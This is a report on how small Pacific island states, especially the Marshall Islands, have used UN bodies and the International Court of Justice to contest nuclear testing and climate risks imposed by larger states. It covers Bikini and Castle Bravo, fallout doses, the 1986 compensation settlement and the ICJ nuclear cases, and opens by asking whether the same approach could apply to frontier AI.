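# How small, exposed states gained influence over nuclear weapons and climate change, and whether the same could work for AI

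## The states, the courts and the idea of an imposed risk

For decades, small island countries in the Pacific have contested dangers that larger states created, first from nuclear weapons and later from climate change. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued nuclear-armed states. Vanuatu led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. Neither country could threaten anyone with force or sanctions. Both argued instead that larger states were exposing them to serious harm without ever asking them, largely for those states' own benefit. The same argument seems open to the many states that host no company or project building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its value to them depends on how much it achieved for the islands.

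### Five island states

The Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Kiribati, Tuvalu and Palau belong to the small island developing states, a UN grouping of mostly low-lying or remote countries with shared vulnerabilities. The figures below come from profiles of each country by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

| Country | Population | GDP per head (US$) | Aid as a share of GDP | Largest source of development finance, 2008–2024 |
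|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 38,182 | 7,464 | 53% | United States (65%) |
| Vanuatu | 324,085 | 3,903 | 21% | Australia (37%) |
| Kiribati | 133,527 | 2,569 | 45% | Australia (31%) |
| Tuvalu | 9,727 | 5,757 | 146% | Australia (23%) |
| Palau | 17,707 | 18,185 | 12% | United States (28%) |

Together the five have about 523,000 people, roughly the population of one mid-sized city. They also have five of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and each of those votes counts for as much as China's or India's. (Tuvalu's aid can exceed its GDP because GDP measures only what the country itself produces, while aid comes from outside.)

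The Marshall Islands, a chain of atolls in the northern Pacific, gets most of its development money from the United States, so a Marshallese government that confronts Washington over nuclear weapons is confronting its main funder. Most of the American money arrives under a Compact of Free Association, a treaty that the United States renewed in March 2024 for 20 years and about $2.3 billion. Palau also has a Compact, worth around $889 million over the same period, though it is much richer and lives mainly from tourism. That income is fragile, and visitor numbers fell from around 100,000 a year before the pandemic to 3,412 in 2021. The *2026 Pacific Aid Map Key Findings Report* (Duke, Rajah and Xu, 2026) describes the Compacts as a trade in which the island states receive funding, labour mobility and access to US federal programmes, and the United States receives exclusive military access and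 influence over their foreign and security policy.

Vanuatu, further south, is the most populous of the five and has no single patron. Australia, China and New Zealand have been its largest funders, in that order. The International Monetary Fund rates its risk of debt distress as high. In 2024 its national airline went into liquidation, and a large earthquake later struck its capital.

Kiribati is the poorest of the group, with its people scattered over 32 atolls and one raised coral island. Tuna licences and access fees brought in around 70% of government revenue between 2018 and 2023. Tuvalu has nine atolls and fewer than 10,000 people, and it relies on aid more than any other country. Fishing licences make up about 37% of its projected budget revenue for 2025–26.

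This dependence gives funders leverage, and the islands have few other places to turn: eight donors and development banks supplied 90% of all development finance to the region in 2024, according to Duke and colleagues. But the islands also have things that larger states want. Kiribati switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, and Chinese money has since paid for roads and for aircraft for the national airline. The Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu still recognise Taiwan and receive no Chinese aid. Island governments can trade recognition, military access and fishing rights for concessions that have nothing to do with their exposure to danger. A concession from a larger state can therefore be credited to the argument about imposed risk only once such a trade has been ruled out.

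### What the International Court of Justice can do

The Court is the UN's main judicial body and has 15 judges, who sit in The Hague. It decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions, and the difference between these two roles shaped almost every legal choice the islands made.

In a contentious case before the International Court of Justice, one state sues another. Individuals, companies and campaign groups cannot bring such a case, although a government may take up the claim of one of its nationals. The judges cannot open one themselves. Both states must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court lists three ways of doing so. They can sign a special agreement to submit their dispute jointly. They can be parties to a treaty with a clause that sends disagreements about that treaty to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Or each may have filed a standing declaration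 that accepts jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. These declarations may carry reservations that exclude categories of dispute or set a time limit. A powerful state that has filed no declaration and signed no relevant treaty can therefore avoid being sued there by refusing a special agreement, however much damage it has done.

If a case reaches judgment, the judgment binds the two parties and they cannot appeal. Either side may ask the judges to interpret it, or to revise it if a decisive new fact comes to light. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges members to comply. If the losing state does not, the same article lets the winning state turn to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a measure directed at itself. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after Nicaragua had won a judgment against it.

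An advisory opinion is the Court's non-binding answer to a legal question. No state can ask for one directly. Only five UN organs and 16 specialised agencies have the authority under the Charter to do so, according to *The International Court of Justice*. Under Article 96, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question, while the agencies may ask only about those within the scope of their activities. A government that wants an opinion has to persuade one of these bodies to ask, and the Assembly is the obvious place to try, since every member has a vote there and none has a veto.

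This route helps the government because the request names no defendant, so no state can block it by withholding consent. The Court invites statements from states and organisations that may have useful information, holds hearings if it wishes, and applies the same sources of law as in a lawsuit. It then gives its answer to the body that asked, which usually decides for itself how to act on it.

An advisory opinion is non-binding in the sense that it creates no new obligation, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets already bind states. A government that disregards an opinion takes the risk that its own reading of those rules will not hold up against the Court's. The climate opinion of July 2025 is non-binding in this sense. The General Assembly requested it after a campaign that *When Small Nations Lead* (Aguon, 2025) traces to a network of Pacific students and then to Vanuatu's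 government. A small state can therefore seek either a binding judgment against one state that has consented to the case, or an authoritative statement of the law that applies to all states but that nobody can enforce.

### How the General Assembly votes

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* give each member one vote. They require a two-thirds majority on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. Everything else needs a simple majority. Both majorities are counted among members "present and voting", which the rules define as those who vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count.

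The way votes are counted matters for weak states. A resolution passes by simple majority when yes votes outnumber no votes, and by two-thirds when there are at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. Suppose all 193 members attend, 70 vote yes, 40 vote no and 83 abstain. The resolution passes under the simple-majority rule, with the support of about 36% of the membership, but fails under the two-thirds rule, because 40 no votes require 80 yes votes. If five of the opponents abstain instead, it passes under the two-thirds rule without any new supporters, because 35 no votes require only 70 yes votes. Each opponent who switches to abstaining lowers the number of yes votes needed under that rule by two.

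Abstaining also suits a government that sympathises with a proposal but depends on a power that opposes it. The government cannot count on keeping its abstention private, however, because any representative may request a recorded vote, which shows how each member voted. Abstentions can also weaken the sponsors' case. A resolution that passes 70 to 35 with 88 abstentions is valid, but critics can fairly say that most countries did not endorse it.

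Any member of the General Assembly may submit a proposal, normally in writing and at least a day before the debate. In practice, a core group of a few states usually drafts the text and gathers votes for it. Opponents can move to adjourn the debate, and the Assembly votes on that motion after no more than two further speakers on each side. They can also propose amendments, which members vote on before the main text, or ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, so that a resolution can pass without its most important line. Outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, resolutions are recommendations that members have no legal duty to follow.

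### What it means to impose a risk

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk broadly, as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. The islands complained of risk imposition in a narrower sense, that of exposing others to a chance of serious harm without their consent, usually for one's own benefit.

In a stock example from the philosophical literature, a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. He loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at the friend's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. Most people would still say that the man wronged his friend. He could have refrained, the friend had not agreed to the risk, and the man got whatever thrill there was while the friend bore a one-in-six chance of death. Hansson (2018),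 in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, starts the analysis of any risk decision by sorting the people concerned into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person may hold several of these roles. In the roulette case, the man is both decision-maker and beneficiary, and the friend is only risk-exposed.

Nearly everyone imposes risks on others. Each driver, for example, slightly raises the chance that somebody else in town will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strict right against all such exposure would make human society impossible. It suggests treating the right as a real one that other considerations can override, and looking for a fair exchange of risks. One person may drive and endanger a neighbour because the neighbour may do the same in return, provided that the whole system benefits both.

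By that standard, the islands' complaint looks strong, though less clear-cut than the roulette case. Tuvalu has no nuclear weapons and emits almost no greenhouse gas, so it cannot expose large states to the dangers they impose on it. Larger states can reply, with some justification, that the islands also receive some benefits. Palau and Vanuatu earn much of their income from visitors who arrive on planes that burn fossil fuel. Nuclear-armed states say that deterrence keeps the peace for others too. People dispute whether such benefits make the exchange fair, and the islands cannot easily test the claim when others set the terms.

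Maheshwari and Nyholm locate the wrong in that last point. They argue that imposing a risk becomes domination when the stronger party can decide without any check and the weaker party is often powerless to avoid, resist or contest the decision. Their examples are individuals, but they mean the account to extend to groups and institutions. If they are right, a court hearing or a vote in the Assembly has some value to an exposed state even before the danger shrinks, because it forces the stronger state to answer for a choice it used to make alone, though an islander might reasonably object that a hearing does not stop the sea from rising.

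The nuclear and climate cases also mix risk with harm that has already occurred. Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands injured people and damaged land, while nuclear war is still mostly a risk. Climate change has already caused harm and threatens more. Evidence of past harm makes a complaint far easier to prove, so a state that can point only to possible future harm starts from a weaker position.

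The moral complaint has a counterpart in international law, the duty to prevent cross-border harm. Under this customary rule, a state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders. Courts judge compliance by due diligence, meaning whether the state did what could reasonably be expected of it, so harm alone does not prove that a state broke the rule.

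### Standing, and what counts as influence

"Standing" has two meanings. Legal standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and judges decide who has it. It is separate from jurisdiction, so a state can have legal standing even if its opponent never accepted the Court's authority to hear the case. Diplomatic standing is other states' willingness to listen to a state and follow its proposals on an issue. Judges cannot grant it, and other governments can withdraw it at any time. A state with little diplomatic standing can still sue if the legal conditions are met. A state seeking an advisory opinion through the Assembly needs no legal standing, but it needs enough diplomatic standing to win the vote.

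Does exposure to a danger give a weak state influence over strong ones, and if so, over what? There are reasons to doubt it gives much. States that depend on aid cannot coerce anyone, and the states that create the danger can decline a court's jurisdiction, ignore a resolution or put pressure on a small government whose schools they fund. But every state's vote counts equally, advisory opinions don't require any state's consent, and a country that may lose its land speaks about the danger with a credibility that rich states cannot easily match.

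The answer may differ for each of the things that a campaign can change, and four of them serve as measures of success.

- Words: other governments, resolutions or treaty preambles adopt the exposed state's account of the danger. A text that passes only after its sponsors have removed the central claim is a failure here.
- Law: a new binding rule comes into force, or a court gives an authoritative reading of an old one. What matters is whom the rule binds, since a treaty among states that never created the danger leaves the danger where it was.
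- Money: funds reach the people exposed. A pledge counts as words until somebody pays it.
- Conduct: the states that create the danger do less of what creates it, with fewer warheads or lower emissions.

A change in large states' conduct is the hardest of the four to win and to credit to anyone. Large states cut arsenals to save money and build solar farms because solar power is cheap, so a fall in either danger is weak evidence that island diplomacy worked unless something links the decision to it. Money is also hard to attribute. The Marshall Islands' renewed Compact provides $2.3 billion, a large sum for 38,000 people, but the United States gets military access in return, and a state with the same strategic position and no history of nuclear testing might have obtained a good part of it.

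## Documenting the harm: nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

The Marshallese complaint about nuclear testing rests on better evidence than most claims about dangers imposed by others. A single government exploded the bombs on known dates, near islanders it could count, and kept records. But it kept many of those records secret for decades, and by the time it released them, the Marshallese had signed away their right to sue.

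### From Bikini to the Runit dome

On 24 January 1946 the United States chose Bikini, an atoll in the north of the Marshall Islands, for its first peacetime nuclear tests. It asked the inhabitants to leave only after it had made this decision. *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) describes how Commodore Ben Wyatt put the request to them after church on 10 February. American soldiers had freed the islanders from a brutal Japanese occupation two years earlier, and the Bikinians could not bring themselves to refuse. On 7 March, 167 people left for another atoll, Rongerik, believing they could return.

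*Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes what happened to the Bikinians next. They reportedly starved on Rongerik. In 1948 the United States moved them twice more, finally to Kili, an island less than half the size of Bikini with no lagoon to fish in. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable again, and some families went back. Scientists then found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and in 1978 the families had to leave again. The people of Enewetak, the other test site, left in 1948. The Marshallese government says their move was presented as lasting three to five years, but they did not return until 1980.

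The United States conducted 67 tests in all, the last in 1958, though some scientific papers count 66. *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Makhijani, 2022), which uses the US Department of Energy's list, counts 23 at Bikini with a combined yield of 76.8 megatons, 43 at Enewetak with 31.7 megatons, and one in the stratosphere. The total yield of about 108.5 megatons equals that of one Hiroshima bomb a day for nearly 20 years.

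Most of the harm to people came from one test, Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the planned 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout drifted east onto inhabited atolls, including Rongelap and Utirik, where children reportedly played in the white debris as if it were snow. American ships took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap and Utirik. Officials knew that radiation on Ailuk, which had about 400 people, would exceed the permitted limits, but they judged that the risk didn't justify the effort of an evacuation.

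In 1957 the US government sent the Rongelap people home. It called the atoll perfectly safe, and noted that their return would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". In 1985 the islanders asked to leave again because they feared the remaining radiation.

During the later clean-up of Enewetak, the US government put contaminated debris into a bomb crater on Runit island and capped it with concrete. The dome was not designed to be leakproof. The crater floor has no lining, and groundwater in contact with the waste rises and falls with the tide. The Department of Energy says a leak would change little, because the surrounding lagoon already holds far more radioactivity than the dome does. That may well be correct, but it is unlikely to reassure the people who fish there.

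### Doses, cancers and the limits of proof

*Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands*, a 2010 study by Simon, Bouville and colleagues conducted largely at the US National Cancer Institute, gives the most thorough estimate of the damage to health. They found that 20 of the tests dropped measurable fallout on inhabited atolls. They estimated how much fallout from each test landed on each atoll, and used urine samples that doctors collected about two weeks after Bravo to work out how much people had swallowed. The table gives the doses for four communities in milligrays, a measure of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. Natural background radiation delivers roughly one to three milligrays a year.

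| Community | Adults, whole body (external dose) | Adults, thyroid (total dose) | Children born in 1952, thyroid (total dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majuro (south) | 9.8 | 33 | 68 |
| Kwajalein (centre) | 22 | 89 | 157 |
| Utirik (north) | 130 | 890 | 2,000 |
| Rongelap (north) | 1,600 | 9,200 | 23,000 |

Thyroid doses were so high because fallout contains radioactive iodine, which the gland concentrates. Only 64 people were on Rongelap itself when the fallout arrived, and 157 were on Utirik. Almost three-quarters of the population lived on the southern atolls, where doses were lowest.

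Simon and colleagues projected that fallout would cause about 170 cancers over the lifetimes of some 25,000 exposed Marshallese, who would develop about 10,600 cancers without it. They attributed about one in 63 of all cancers to fallout, but around a fifth of thyroid cancers and a twentieth of leukaemias. These are model estimates. Nobody has conducted a broad epidemiological study of the population, and the country lacked reliable cancer records for most of the period.

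Examining people directly gave a less certain answer. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 people born before Bravo, about 60% of those still alive, and found 57 who had or had once had thyroid cancer (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). The odds of thyroid cancer were about 1.7 times as high in the quarter with the highest estimated doses as in the quarter with the lowest. But the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 3.83, so chance could explain the difference. The study also excluded people who were on Rongelap in 1954, because their doses were too high for its method, so the result provides little evidence about the worst-hit community.

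The science supports the claim that the tests caused cancers, but it can rarely show that they caused a particular person's cancer. If claimants had to prove what caused their own illnesses, most of the estimated 170 people with cancers caused by the tests would lose, along with nearly everyone else. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the Marshall Islands set up to judge claims, was more generous. Simon and colleagues report that it had made 2,046 personal injury awards by June 2004, including 72 for skin burns. The awards covered more than cancer, so this figure does not contradict the estimate of 170, but it suggests that the number of successful claims depends heavily on who has to prove what.

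American files did more than any medical study could to help the Marshallese show who was responsible. *A compilation of nuclear weapons test detonation data* (Simon, 1997) reports that the yields of 44 tests were secret until December 1993, when the US Department of Energy released them after a request from the Marshallese government. In 1995 an advisory committee appointed by the US government, working from official records, found that doctors who studied and treated exposed islanders had apparently not sought or obtained their consent, and it recommended an apology.

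The files also undermine the official explanation that Bravo was an accident caused by an unexpectedly large blast and a shift in the wind. A later US defence study, cited by OHCHR, called the yield "not a total surprise" and found that the wind shift did not contribute significantly to the fallout on Rongelap and Utirik. A government cannot easily dismiss evidence written by its own officials, but the US government also decides what to release. It has declassified over 10 million pages and estimates that at least 40 million more await review.

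### Petitions from a people without a state

In 1954 the Marshallese had no state, so they could not sue at the International Court of Justice or vote in the General Assembly, but they could petition the UN. In 1947 the Security Council had approved a trusteeship under which the United States governed the islands and agreed to protect the inhabitants' health. The UN Charter allowed the Trusteeship Council, which supervised such territories, to accept petitions from the people living in them. Colonial subjects elsewhere generally had no such right.

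The Marshallese wrote to the UN on 20 April 1954, seven weeks after the Bravo test. In *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), they first assured the UN that they were not rejecting American administration. They then asked for all tests in the area to stop immediately or, if more were absolutely necessary, for every possible precaution. The United States exploded another bomb while the petition was pending.

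At the Council's hearings in July, the American delegate said that no other place under US jurisdiction would have been less dangerous, and that everyone exposed had recovered. Some members objected on legal grounds. *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council* (Bugher, 1954), a memorandum by a US Atomic Energy Commission doctor who had joined the delegation, summarised their argument that a power to set land aside for security purposes did not include a power to test hydrogen bombs on it, and that such tests were incompatible with the duty to protect the islanders' health. Bugher thought little of these arguments, but they look rather strong today.

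The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954), a resolution of 15 July, recommended that the United States take precautions if it considered more tests necessary. This granted the petitioners' second request but not their first, and left the United States to decide whether its own tests were needed. Under the Charter, half of the Council's members administered trust territories themselves and had little reason to restrict another administrator.

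In March 1956, with a new series of tests approaching, the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee's *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People’s Petition to the United Nations* (1956) repeated Marshallese leaders' demands to a visiting UN mission. The United States replied that stopping was "not yet possible", and the Council reaffirmed its earlier resolution. OHCHR counts 49 further tests.

Testing in the islands ended in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium, but the petitions contributed little to this. Bravo had also contaminated Japanese fishermen, and the National Security Archive describes worldwide outrage and pressure for a test ban. The petitions later became useful as dated proof that the islanders had objected while the tests could still be stopped, and that both the United States and the UN knew it. Marshallese president Hilda Heine still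 relied on them 70 years later when she told UN members that the tests had continued despite her people's objections, the Pacific Islands News Association reported.

### The settlement and the unpaid awards

The trusteeship ended in October 1986, when the Compact of Free Association with the United States took effect. In section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for loss or damage from the tests, a considerable concession that campaigners still cite. In exchange, the Marshall Islands accepted a separate agreement under the same section, which provided a $150 million trust fund in "full settlement of all claims, past, present and future" and barred the Marshallese from suing the United States over the testing programme.

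The Nuclear Claims Tribunal, established in 1987 under that agreement, assessed more than $2.3 billion in personal injury and property claims from four atolls, about eight times the country's current annual GDP. The original $150 million would have covered 6.5% of the claims, even if every dollar had gone to claimants. The Tribunal paid each claimant a fraction of their award, and OHCHR found that no one had received full compensation.

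The United States says it has paid affected communities about $850 million, including money from before the Compact, which is only 37% of the Tribunal's figure. American officials can fairly object that the Tribunal was a Marshallese body and that Washington never agreed to pay whatever it awarded. Some of the money, from a nuclear fund for the Bikini islanders, was also squandered, and American officials faced criticism over this in 2023, according to PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023).

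Claimants tried two ways around the settlement. The first was to sue in American courts, where islanders argued that the tests had deprived them of property. Judges dismissed the claims in 1987 and again in 2009 without deciding what the tests had done, because they held that the settlement left them without jurisdiction.

The second was a clause in the agreement. It allowed the Marshall Islands to ask for more compensation if injuries came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". The government filed such a request with the US Congress in 2000, citing newly declassified information. A State Department working group concluded in 2004 that the request did not meet the criteria. Congress has never acted on the request, and the clause does not oblige it to.

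The settlement can be defended as fair because Marshallese voters approved the Compact in a plebiscite, and a government that pays to settle a dispute normally expects the matter to end there. But OHCHR points out that the Marshallese negotiated while still under American authority and without information that only the Americans held.

The Marshallese settled all future claims in 1986 without knowing the yields of 44 of the tests, which stayed secret for another seven years.

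The Compact's renewal gave the Marshallese government a chance to reopen the question of compensation. But it could hardly threaten to walk away, because the United States is its main funder and is responsible for its defence. In August 2023 it learned that a US plan to widen compensation for nuclear victims left out the Marshallese, as PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023) recounts.

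The renewed agreements took effect on 1 May 2024 and left the 1986 settlement unchanged. They include $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to improve access to documents that the Marshall Islands had already received. The US government estimates that declassifying further records on the 67 tests would cost between $100 million and $200 million. None of the Compact's $2.3 billion is reparation, although the amount happens to match the Tribunal's awards.

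### Back to the United Nations

The courts were closed to the Marshallese government and Congress had not responded, so it took its case to the UN Human Rights Council, where it needed neither American consent nor legal standing. On 7 October 2022 the Council adopted a neutrally titled resolution, *Technical assistance and capacity-building to address the human rights implications* (2022) of the nuclear legacy. Five Pacific states had introduced the text and Australia backed it, according to Islands Business' *Marshall Islands to receive UN support over nuclear legacy*. The resolution asked for a UN report and did not demand reparations. This probably helped it pass without a vote, but it also meant that no state had to take a position on whether to pay them.

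The OHCHR report that followed in 2024 went further than the resolution, recommending that the United States consider a formal apology, release its records as fully as possible and consider funding full reparation. It also gave the Marshallese an argument against their 1986 settlement, which it said does not necessarily rule out such steps under international law. The report relied on the International Court of Justice's non-binding 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, in which the judges doubted that a territory can make a genuine international agreement with the power that governs it.

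The Human Rights Council asked for a second report in 2024, and the United States withdrew from the Council in 2025. When OHCHR presented the new report on 1 October 2026, American diplomats stayed away, according to the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The Marshallese delegation asked how there could be justice when those responsible called the matter settled. This time OHCHR also addressed the UN's own role, suggesting that the Trusteeship Council, which still formally exists, consider acknowledging and apologising for the effects of the tests it had allowed to continue.

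Six days later the Human Rights Council adopted another resolution by consensus, which Samoa presented for a core group of Pacific states that had grown from five to eight in four years. PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026) reports that the resolution requests continued technical assistance. The Marshallese account of the tests is now in UN documents that no member voted against, but the process has changed almost nothing about compensation. The United States, the government that could pay, has not apologised to the Marshallese or reopened the settlement, and it is absent from the Council where they are making their case.

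The settlement covered only claims arising from the tests, so the Marshall Islands was free to challenge the weapons that nuclear-armed states still hold. Its government did so at the International Court of Justice in 2014.

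## Suing the states responsible: the nuclear cases at the International Court of Justice

Forty-one years before the Marshall Islands filed its cases, Australia and New Zealand went to the same court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. Both were larger and richer than the small island states, but they were much weaker than France, and their protests had achieved nothing. They eventually got most of what they wanted, although the Court never decided whether the tests were legal.

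### France's promise to stop

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear weapons, including several hydrogen bombs, in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. It planned more tests for 1973, and according to Australia, the French government told its parliament on 2 May that protests would not change the programme. Australia and New Zealand filed separate cases a week later.

In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia made something close to a legal version of the complaint about imposed risk. It argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that France was taking away its right to decide whether its people should face radiation from artificial sources. The French reply was that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health in any report since 1967, and that without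 proven damage France had broken no rule.

The Court's jurisdiction was doubtful from the start. In a 1966 declaration, France had accepted its jurisdiction except in disputes about activities connected with national defence. Australia therefore relied mainly on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France said had lapsed with the League of Nations. France called the Court "manifestly not competent" to hear the case, appointed nobody to represent it and stayed away from the hearings.

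On 22 June 1973 the judges nevertheless ordered interim measures, temporary instructions to protect both sides' rights until the final decision. They voted 8 to 6 that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. At this stage Australia had to show only a plausible basis for jurisdiction, and the judges found that UN scientific reports did not rule out irreparable damage. New Zealand won a similar order the same day by the same margin, as the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973) records. France tested again that summer and the next.

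Fiji, which had been independent for less than three years, asked to join both cases on 16 May 1973. The Court postponed its decision and then held that the requests had lapsed when the main cases ended. Fiji would probably have failed anyway. In a declaration attached to the order of the International Court of Justice (1974), one judge observed that Fiji and France had no reciprocal obligation to accept the Court's jurisdiction. Without one, Fiji had no way to sue France, even if it received the same fallout as its neighbours.

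The cases ended because France changed its position outside the courtroom. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* lists seven occasions between June and October 1974 on which French officials indicated that atmospheric testing would stop after that year's series. The judges held that a government can legally bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return, and that France had done so. On 20 December 1974, they ruled by 9 votes to 6 that the dispute had disappeared, leaving them nothing to judge.

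This reasoning was generous to France. Australia had asked the Court to declare further tests unlawful as well as to stop them, but the majority treated ending the tests as its real aim. Australia and New Zealand also thought that the French statements left room for more tests, and the Court did not reopen the hearings to let them comment on the latest statements. Nor did the Court decide whether a state may drop fallout on another without its consent, which was the question that mattered most to other exposed countries.

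France never tested in the atmosphere again, so the suits coincided with the kind of change in conduct that is hardest to win, but it is less clear that they caused it. The French president's office said in June 1974 that France could move its tests underground because of the stage its weapons programme had reached. The rulings did at least turn a policy France could have reversed into an obligation it could not freely reconsider. But France had already made sure that nobody could sue it in this way again in January 1974, when it withdrew its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and gave notice that it was leaving the 1928 treaty.

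### New Zealand's return in 1995

On 13 June 1995 France announced a final series of eight nuclear tests in the South Pacific, this time underground. New Zealand could not start a new case without French consent. It relied instead on paragraph 63 of the 1974 judgment, which allowed it to return to the Court if something undermined the judgment's basis.

New Zealand filed its request on 21 August. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia asked to join, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995). France held its first test on 5 September, before the judges had ruled. On 22 September they dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3, along with the five other countries' applications. The United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* explains that the 1974 judgment rested on a promise about atmospheric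 tests, so only new atmospheric tests could have reopened it.

New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the Court had decided on "purely technical grounds", The Independent reported. He was right that the judges had not considered whether the tests were lawful, but the technicality came from the wording of the promise that had ended New Zealand's first case. A state that accepts a promise in place of a judgment has to check what the promise leaves out. France stopped testing in January 1996 after six of the eight planned tests, amid worldwide protests and without an order from the Court.

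### Nine applications and three cases

The Marshall Islands filed its applications on 24 April 2014 against all nine states that it said possessed nuclear weapons. To prepare, it had deposited a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction exactly a year earlier. The timing mattered because the United Kingdom's declaration excluded claims from states that had accepted jurisdiction less than 12 months before filing.

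Only three of the nine applications became cases. Of the nuclear-armed states, only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan accepted compulsory jurisdiction, as Nina Sofie Pedersen and Sebastian Brixey-Williams of the British think tank BASIC note in *Implications of the Marshall Islands Case for nuclear disarmament*. The Marshall Islands invited China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States to accept jurisdiction for this one dispute, and none did.

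None of the three remaining defendants had tested weapons in the Marshall Islands. Together they held less than 3% of the world's nuclear warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2014. Even a complete victory would therefore not have bound any of the states with the largest arsenals.

The Marshall Islands based its claim on a duty to negotiate and asked for no compensation (International Court of Justice, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, 2016). Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The Court had said in a 1996 advisory opinion that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

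The Marshall Islands argued that the United Kingdom had broken this duty by opposing other states' efforts to start negotiations and by modernising weapons it meant to keep indefinitely. It asked the judges to order the United Kingdom to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the claims against them relied on an equivalent duty in customary law, which is harder to prove because no agreed text defines it.

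On the same day the Marshall Islands sued the United States in a federal court in California, which did not require the American government to accept an international court's jurisdiction. A judge dismissed that case in February 2015. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2017, holding that private parties and foreign states cannot enforce Article VI in American courts and that disarmament talks are a matter for the government and Congress. Neither the International Court of Justice nor the American courts ruled on the United States' conduct.

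### Sixteen judges and two statements

The United Kingdom raised five objections, and the Court ruled on only one. The Court's jurisdiction covers "legal disputes", and the United Kingdom said there was no dispute when the Marshall Islands filed the case. The Court agreed on 5 October 2016, holding that a dispute exists only if the evidence shows that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the applicant positively opposed its views.

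The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-armed states at the UN to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. The judges read this as encouragement, since it accused nobody of breaking the law. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, a Marshallese representative said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The judges found this was still not enough, because Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the speaker had not mentioned anything Britain in particular had done.

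The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter with Britain directly, although senior British officials had visited the country before the case. It pointed instead to the two governments' votes at the UN, including on a December 2013 General Assembly resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, which it had supported and Britain had opposed. The Court answered that such resolutions contain many propositions, so a vote on the whole text does not reveal a state's legal position on each one. The judges also refused to count the lawsuit, or what each side had said during it, as proof of a dispute.

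The International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by India* (2016) and *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by Pakistan* (2016) report nearly identical reasoning in the other two cases. In each case, the judges voted first on whether to uphold the objection and then on whether the case could go on.

| Respondent | No dispute existed | The case cannot proceed |
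|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8–8, decided by the President's casting vote | 9–7 |
| India | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 9–7 | 10–6 |

The extra vote for India and Pakistan came from Vice-President Yusuf, who thought the British case was different. In his dissent, he criticised his colleagues for treating the three cases as almost identical. Britain was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had consistently opposed resolutions calling for immediate negotiations, while the Marshall Islands had said at Nayarit that the treaty required such negotiations. Yusuf believed this was the beginning of a dispute, which the two sides' arguments in court had then made plain.

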